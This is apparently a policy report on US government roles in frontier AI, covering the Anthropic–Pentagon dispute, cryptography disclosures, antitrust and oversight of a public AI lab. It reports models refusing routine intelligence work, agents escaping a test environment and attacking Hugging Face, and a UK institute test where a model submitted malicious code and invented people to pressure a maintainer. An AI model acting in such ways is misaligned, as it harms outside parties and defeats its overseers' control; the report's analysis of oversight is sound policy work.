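Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two then argued about its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and he and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On March 3, Hegseth barred the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which reached opposite results.

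| Law | Court | How the court read the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco, August 2026 | The risk must come from an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems | Unlawful |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), September 25, 2026 | A supplier can be a risk whatever its motive | Lawful, by 2–1 |

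The Pentagon's case rests on reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people could die if a model began refusing requests during an operation. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) adds that some of the refusals involved threat assessments and intercepted messages describing violence, which are ordinary material for an intelligence analyst. The democratic argument for government control also supports the Pentagon, because Anthropic's leaders are not elected.

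Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin agreed, finding that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

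The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

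On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request. The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

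There was no public sign of a decision on the petition by early December. The three judges had delayed the effect of their ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but the Pentagon had already begun removing Claude from its systems much earlier in the year. The ruling does not bar civilian agencies from using Claude.

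Anthropic has kept its two limits despite the dispute, so there is no evidence that the dispute weakened the company's safety practices. But if the ruling stands, a supplier that openly trains a model to refuse some requests risks losing its military business, even if it has done nothing underhand. Other developers may therefore set fewer limits or avoid discussing them. This is an inference, and it would be hard to confirm because companies rarely announce that they have dropped a safeguard to please a customer.

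The pressure could also do some good. A model that refuses unpredictably is a poor tool for a soldier, and its behavior suggests that its makers do not fully control it. Anthropic responded to complaints about such refusals by building Claude Gov, a version that does more national security work but keeps the two limits. That seems better than a general-purpose model that either refuses routine intelligence work or follows every order.

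### Sharing nuclear secrets

A developer cannot easily test whether its model can give out dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The information needed to check the model's answers is classified, and most of the developer's staff cannot legally see it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, can check the answers, and it began testing Claude in a classified setting in 2024.

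NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones about topics such as reactors or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a small program that sorts conversations into types, and in 2025 reported about 96 percent accuracy in early tests on artificial conversations. Real conversations are messier, so the classifier is probably less accurate in actual use. But Anthropic could hardly have built it as well alone, and NNSA did not have to train a frontier model to help.

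### The request to pause cryptography research

In cryptography, the companies themselves discovered something the government wanted to keep quiet. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Companies and governments have begun replacing this encryption with "post-quantum" methods, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers.

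In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) bases this account on a December 3 New York Times story that relies on unnamed sources. The request seems to have had no legal order behind it, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber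 Security Centre, separately confirmed a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

The public learned of this in a confusing week. On November 30, Anthropic announced a different finding, a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later, the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies in calling for faster encryption upgrades, but joined other agencies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

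In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use, though not in the official American post-quantum standards, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

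The statement defended testing models for these abilities before release and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. It did not announce a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the statement as a sign that the work was continuing.

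The companies' security improved, although they might have taken the same steps without the NSA. The government's influence is easier to see in what the companies published. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two earlier attacks that Claude helped find, one on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither threatened a system in use. The later findings concern cryptography that is in use, so it is sensible to keep the method secret while people replace that cryptography.

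A long pause would be harder to defend, because it would stop developers from finding out what their models can do. A company that doesn't test for code-breaking may release a model that is good at it.

Long secrecy also does harm. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept it secret after talks with the NSA, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. IBM's cipher resisted the attack, but other designers spent those years building ciphers without knowing they had to resist it. The NSA has a conflict of interest in such cases, since weak ciphers make its spying easier. But in December 2026 it urged everyone to replace the weak cryptography, which is evidence that it put defence first this time.

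### Antitrust limits on safety cooperation

Developers might be more careful if they could agree to be careful together. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped a test environment, and hundreds attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then slowed its development work. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that on September 12 Amodei cited the incident in an essay urging all frontier developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day.

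Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint slowdown could closely resemble an agreement to limit output. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

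Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies made the subscriptions worth less by agreeing to slow down. Their lawyers argue that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

That argument has a strong precedent. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that only Congress could make such an exception to antitrust law.

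The plaintiffs will have more trouble proving that the companies agreed to anything. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. These may not show an agreement, because several chief executives can praise the same idea on the same day without promising each other anything.

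Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks genuine safety work is already legal. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance.

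The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and did not ask for comments on possible replacements until February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The table gives a rough judgement of the legal risk of different kinds of cooperation.

| What the developers do together | Antitrust risk | Reason |
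|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and software flaws | Low | A 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC accepts this kind of sharing |
| Test each other's released models | Low | It does not limit what anyone sells |
| Agree on common safety standards | Moderate | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason, but a standard can exclude smaller firms |
| Agree to delay releases or slow training | High | It resembles an agreement to limit output |

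OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in summer 2025 (*Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, Bloomberg Law, 2025), so antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of an investigation may still deter useful projects. That is plausible, particularly now that a lawsuit has followed a public essay within a week, but there is no well-documented case of developers abandoning a safety project for this reason.

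The White House has tried bringing the companies together itself. On September 29, six of them signed a one-page accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board review. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" do these things, and that nothing in the accord binds them. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in early December to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

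A White House meeting does not protect AI companies from antitrust suits. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval from officials was no defence for oil companies that had fixed prices. A supervised voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would protect AI companies better.

### If the government also built frontier models

No government is known to have trained a frontier model while also testing other developers' models, so predictions about one that did both are inferences. The cases above support some of these predictions better than others.

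A public laboratory would probably make the government better at testing models. People who have trained a large model know where its faults are likely to be and which company explanations to doubt. VandeHei reports that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models thoroughly, so there is room for more expertise. But CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI found ways around OpenAI's biological safeguards, without building frontier models. Governments can also get some of the same experience by training small models, such as the $35,000 ones in *Alignment Pretraining*.

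The laboratory could set an example by publishing its safety tests and failures, and by delaying any model that did badly. Developers do copy each other. After Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one within nine months. However, companies might dismiss a public laboratory's example because it would not have to sell anything. Secrecy would also weaken the example, and the US government has recently classified its cyber threshold and reportedly kept a NIST report unpublished for political reasons.

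The most serious concern is that developers might trust government testers less. Developers now show these testers unreleased models and details of their safeguards. If the same government were building a competing model, developers would have an obvious reason to show less, even under a confidentiality agreement. Separating the government's builders from its testers would help, but a developer might still wonder what information the two groups shared.

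Some evidence suggests that this trust is stronger than it looks. Anthropic reported its cryptographic discoveries to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Companies have also kept supplying models and computing power to the Genesis Mission while DOE helps Arcee build Genesis-Science-1. Neither case fully tests the trust, because the NSA was not competing with Anthropic and Genesis-Science-1 is unlikely to take customers from OpenAI. If an agency did compete with them, developers would probably keep reporting discoveries that threatened the whole internet but become more guarded about the training methods that keep them ahead.

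A military model could also take some pressure off companies. If the Pentagon had a good model of its own, it would have less reason to punish a supplier for limiting how its model is used. Anthropic could then keep its rules against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the public might be no safer, because the model the military used might have no such rules.

In a mathematical model of a race, an extra competitor usually raises the risk, so a government laboratory might make every developer hurry. This is more likely for a laboratory under the Pentagon than for one at the Department of Energy, because Hegseth's strategy puts speed ahead of alignment. A government laboratory could at least slow down without antitrust risk. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because it is part of the federal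 government. But a company that agreed to slow down alongside the laboratory could still face a lawsuit, and companies would have little reason to slow down if the laboratory did not.

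## Setting safety rules for a government programme

Neither antitrust law nor most of the safety laws that now bind AI companies would apply to a federal AI laboratory. Congress would have to write rules specifically for the laboratory. It has written such rules for nuclear power, and the executive branch has written them several times for research on dangerous viruses. In both cases, the government struggled to restrain work that it also wanted to succeed.

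### Whether existing safety laws would cover an agency

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) came first. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and goes further than the other two by requiring yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

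The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a "person" who trains such a model and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

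A federal agency is not a developer under the New York and Illinois laws, because a developer must be a "person", which both laws define as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental organisation. California's law doesn't define "person", but an agency could still argue that its appropriations don't count towards the law's revenue threshold. The laws also define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer, so a laboratory with equally good methods could work at the frontier without training a model that meets the definition.

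A national laboratory is a harder case because a contractor usually runs it. If Argonne, which is in Illinois, used Solstice to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, its contractor would seem to fit the state's definition of a large developer, because it is a private company owned by the University of Chicago, which has billions of dollars in annual revenue. But Illinois probably couldn't enforce its law at the laboratory.

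The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Supreme Court has long held that states cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress agrees. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it held that a Post Office driver did not need a Maryland driving licence. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about the company that then ran the Portsmouth uranium plant, the Court explained that this protection from state regulation covers a federally owned site doing federal work even if a contractor operates it.

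Congress can give up the protection, but only by saying so clearly. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Court held that Ohio could not fine DOE for past violations of pollution law at another uranium plant. Later that year, Congress changed the federal hazardous-waste law to let states impose such fines. It could do the same for AI, although one federal law would be simpler than letting each state regulate the laboratories inside its borders.

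A company that works for an agency remains subject to state law, with some exceptions. All three states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. A company would not, for example, have to assess deaths that a lawful military operation might cause using its model. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency could write secrecy terms that override a duty to publish.

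New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research at the state's colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium. California's law has no such exemption for universities, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

The European Union's AI Act covers public authorities that release AI models. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must normally test it, reduce any severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Falcon 180B, Apertus and the largest K2-Horizon model all took fewer operations to train, so these duties would not have applied even if their makers had been in the EU.

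The act also has wide exclusions. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. It excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing done before a model is released. A public laboratory would have to comply if it offered a very large model to European companies, but a defence ministry could keep the same model for its own forces without complying. A laboratory could study a dangerous model internally for months before the act applied to it.

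In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test AI before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The guidance covers the use of AI but does not limit what an agency may train, and it excludes national security systems.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the conflicting jobs of encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and protecting the public from the stations' hazards. The AEC was also responsible for making the country's nuclear weapons.

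The conflict affected safety research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also controlled most of the money for safety research, and he gave priority to a new design called the breeder reactor. Meanwhile, the regulatory staff were licensing ordinary water-cooled reactors and wanted to know whether the emergency cooling would work. In tests on a small mock-up in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The mock-up was too crude to prove that a real reactor would fail. But when the AEC held hearings on its cooling rules in 1972 and 1973, experts from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the rules.

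In 1965 the AEC's researchers estimated that the worst possible accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people. The commission withheld this work until 1973, when critics were using the Freedom of Information Act to get it. It was also slow to obey general laws. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's reading of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery" of the act.

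Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing power stations and received its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the promoters of nuclear power for money. A separate agency, which became part of DOE in 1977, took over nuclear research and weapons.

The split did not change attitudes at once. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the NRC still had some of the old promotional outlook. A regulator can also lose independence later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

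The larger failure was at the government's own sites. The 1974 law left the weapons plants outside the NRC's authority, so DOE continued to run them and supervise itself. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, and the plant's contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Cleaning up the old weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch over these plants. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its five members, who are nuclear safety experts, and no more than three may be from the same party. DOE must give the board access and answer its recommendations but, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, does not have to accept them.

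A public AI laboratory would resemble a nuclear weapons plant more than a private nuclear power station, because the government would own the dangerous technology. Putting the builders and testers in separate agencies would fix only part of the problem. The testers would also need legal authority over the government's own models, a power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never received over the weapons plants.

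### Rules for research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might begin. An accident in such a laboratory could cause a pandemic. Much of this research in the United States depends on federal grants, so the government restricts it mainly by attaching conditions to the money.

In 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments of this kind on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. The agency that wanted to pay for a project decided whether it was risky enough to send to the department's expert panel. Only a handful of projects reached the panel, and the department did not publish its members' names. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2023 that the standard for referring a project was too vague.

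A broader policy, which the White House published in 2024, had up to four stages:

1. The scientist checks whether the experiment involves a listed pathogen and could have a listed dangerous result.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution reviews that judgement and helps write a plan for reducing the risks.
3. The agency funding the work reviews the project and the plan.
4. If the experiment could create or strengthen a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, a panel at the agency's parent department reviews it too. The panel considers whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

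This policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Under the new policy, institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health then identified about 40 projects that the suspension might cover, some of them on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

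The history shows that a government can stop its own research quickly by withholding money, but that such limits are unstable when they rest on executive policy. Officials changed the approach four times in eleven years, and the 2025 suspension began before they had settled which experiments it covered. Rules for an AI laboratory would be more stable if they were set by statute, with definitions that the laboratory knows before it starts work.

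The panel's question about safer experiments would work well for AI. An agency could be required to show that neither a smaller model nor one it can already buy would serve its purpose. The method of choosing projects for review would work less well, because it depends on predicting what an experiment will produce. AI developers often cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do, so reviewers would have to assess a project before training and again as results came in.

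### An incident at a public testing institute

A public body has already lost control of an AI test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was measuring how well several models could solve a computer security exercise. In 10 of 122 attempts, the models took unapproved actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, a model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

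The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards, as testers often do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) admits that the institute had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring took up to three days to catch the activity, because nobody had built a system to watch the test live. Staff then stopped all the tests within about an hour. The institute has promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and plans an outside review by METR.

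Because the conditions were unusual, the incident is weak evidence of how these models behave in ordinary use, but it is better evidence about the institutions that handle them. The institute exists to study AI risks and employs specialists in them, yet its precautions did not keep up with the models it was testing. An agency that trained frontier models would work with them earlier and for longer, often before anyone had added safeguards, and it might have less expertise.

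### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the most detailed set of rules for such an agency. She designed them for a hypothetical US project that had absorbed the leading companies, but most would also suit a smaller public laboratory. She takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. The table summarises her seven features and the existing practices she compares them with.

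| Feature | How it would work | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Technical teams report on fixed dates, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability | The NRC's process for staff who disagree about safety |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run briefly; longer halts need more senior approval | Toyota workers' power to stop the production line |
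| Oversight board | Civilian experts can approve or forbid new training runs and risky uses | The NRC's five commissioners |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general for particular federal programmes |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office follows rival countries' progress and prepares for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
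| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an international agreement | A joint US-Soviet experiment in 1988 on monitoring nuclear tests |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up research | No close equivalent |

The board would use its main power at set checkpoints: before pretraining, after pretraining, before staff use the model for their own research, and before the model gets access to new data or systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the project would stop if the evidence was unclear.

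The geopolitics office would be separate because the people building the model would have a reason, especially in a race, to exaggerate how close China was in order to get more money or fewer delays. The office would also have to plan how to persuade China to stop its project if the United States stopped its own.

Hastings-Woodhouse also announces four priorities for the project's leaders but describes only three. She says they should keep measuring how hard it is to control advanced AI, remain able to give up a rapid programme, and plan from the start for what they would do if it succeeded.

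The features are best read as one researcher's informed proposals, because the evidence for them is fairly weak. She says that "semi-structured interviews" with experts informed them, but not how many people she interviewed, who they were or how she chose them. She also doesn't report which features most of the experts supported, or whether any of them objected. Nobody has tried the full set on a frontier AI project.

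Some of these rules are better supported by experience outside AI. Aviation and manufacturing have long let junior staff raise an alarm, and the nuclear industry has to show that its reactors meet set safety limits. But reactor engineers have decades of data on how their equipment fails. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If the board applied its standard strictly, it would therefore probably have to pause the project at some point.

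People who want the agency to race China will find that unacceptable, but those who want a public laboratory because it would be more careful than a company should welcome it. Congress should decide which purpose it wants the agency to serve before funding the project, because a board is unlikely to succeed if it has to overrule a president in the middle of a race.

### How secrecy weakens oversight

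A government frontier laboratory would have good reasons to keep some things secret, including its model weights, its best training methods and any new ways its models found to attack computers. But this secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes.

Legislators would know less about a highly secret AI programme. The Pentagon must normally report its most secret programmes to the congressional defence committees each year, but 10 U.S.C. 119 lets the defence secretary withhold details from those reports and give them only to the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. A similar law covers NNSA. A handful of legislators might then be the only people in Congress able to question a training run, and they may have no expert to advise them. They also could not explain their worries to the colleagues who vote on its budget.

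Auditors face limits as well. Inspectors general can normally read their agencies' records and demand information, but the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some national security matters, and must then inform Congress. GAO also has restricted access to intelligence programmes. Few people in either office know how to judge the safety of a frontier model.

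Employees who see a danger would have fewer ways to report it. Federal law protects most civil servants who take classified information to an inspector general, but not those who give it to a newspaper. An agency can also suspend an employee's security clearance, which usually ends their work on the project. The Supreme Court sharply limited outside review of such decisions in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

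Contractors' staff can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The main law for civilian contractors does not cover intelligence agencies, so it would also need to change if one such as the NSA ran the laboratory.

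Officials can use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo told staff to keep secret any documents about experiments on people that might turn public opinion against the commission or lead to lawsuits. Radiation experiments of that period became a national scandal decades later.

Secrecy does not have to prevent all oversight. Illinois lets a developer require its auditor to work on the premises and copy nothing, but the auditor must still see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. A federal auditor with a security clearance could work the same way. The laboratory could also publish its total budget and the number of large training runs and incidents without revealing how its models work. The UK institute publicly described its own failure while withholding some details, which suggests that a government body can be more open than the AEC was.

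### A checklist for legislators

Before a legislature pays for a public frontier laboratory, the law that creates it should meet four conditions.

1. **Separate the builder from the tester.** The tester should have its own budget and research staff, and access to every large model the laboratory trains. It should report to Congress as well as the president. Congress would have to give it power to stop a release or the next training run, since the right to make recommendations did too little at the nuclear weapons plants. CAISI could not take on this job under its present statute.

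2. **Fix the stopping conditions in advance.** Before a run begins, the laboratory and the tester should agree in writing which results would stop it and who could restart it. News that a rival is catching up should not be enough to restart it. Congress could hold back part of the money until the tester certified that the laboratory had met the conditions. That would work better than a fine, which would mostly move public money from one federal account to another.

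3. **Report incidents.** The laboratory should tell the tester and the responsible congressional committees within 72 hours, the deadline in New York and Illinois. It should use a broader definition of an incident than the states do. Their laws would probably have missed the July 2026 incident in Britain, because it injured nobody and the model deceived outsiders, not its developer. A public summary should follow, even if some details remain secret.

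4. **Protect the weights.** The laboratory should not start a frontier run until an outside team has tried and failed to steal a test file from its computers. It should keep a list of every copy of the weights, and hold contractors and partner agencies to the same standard. Releasing an open-weight model should need the tester's separate approval, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
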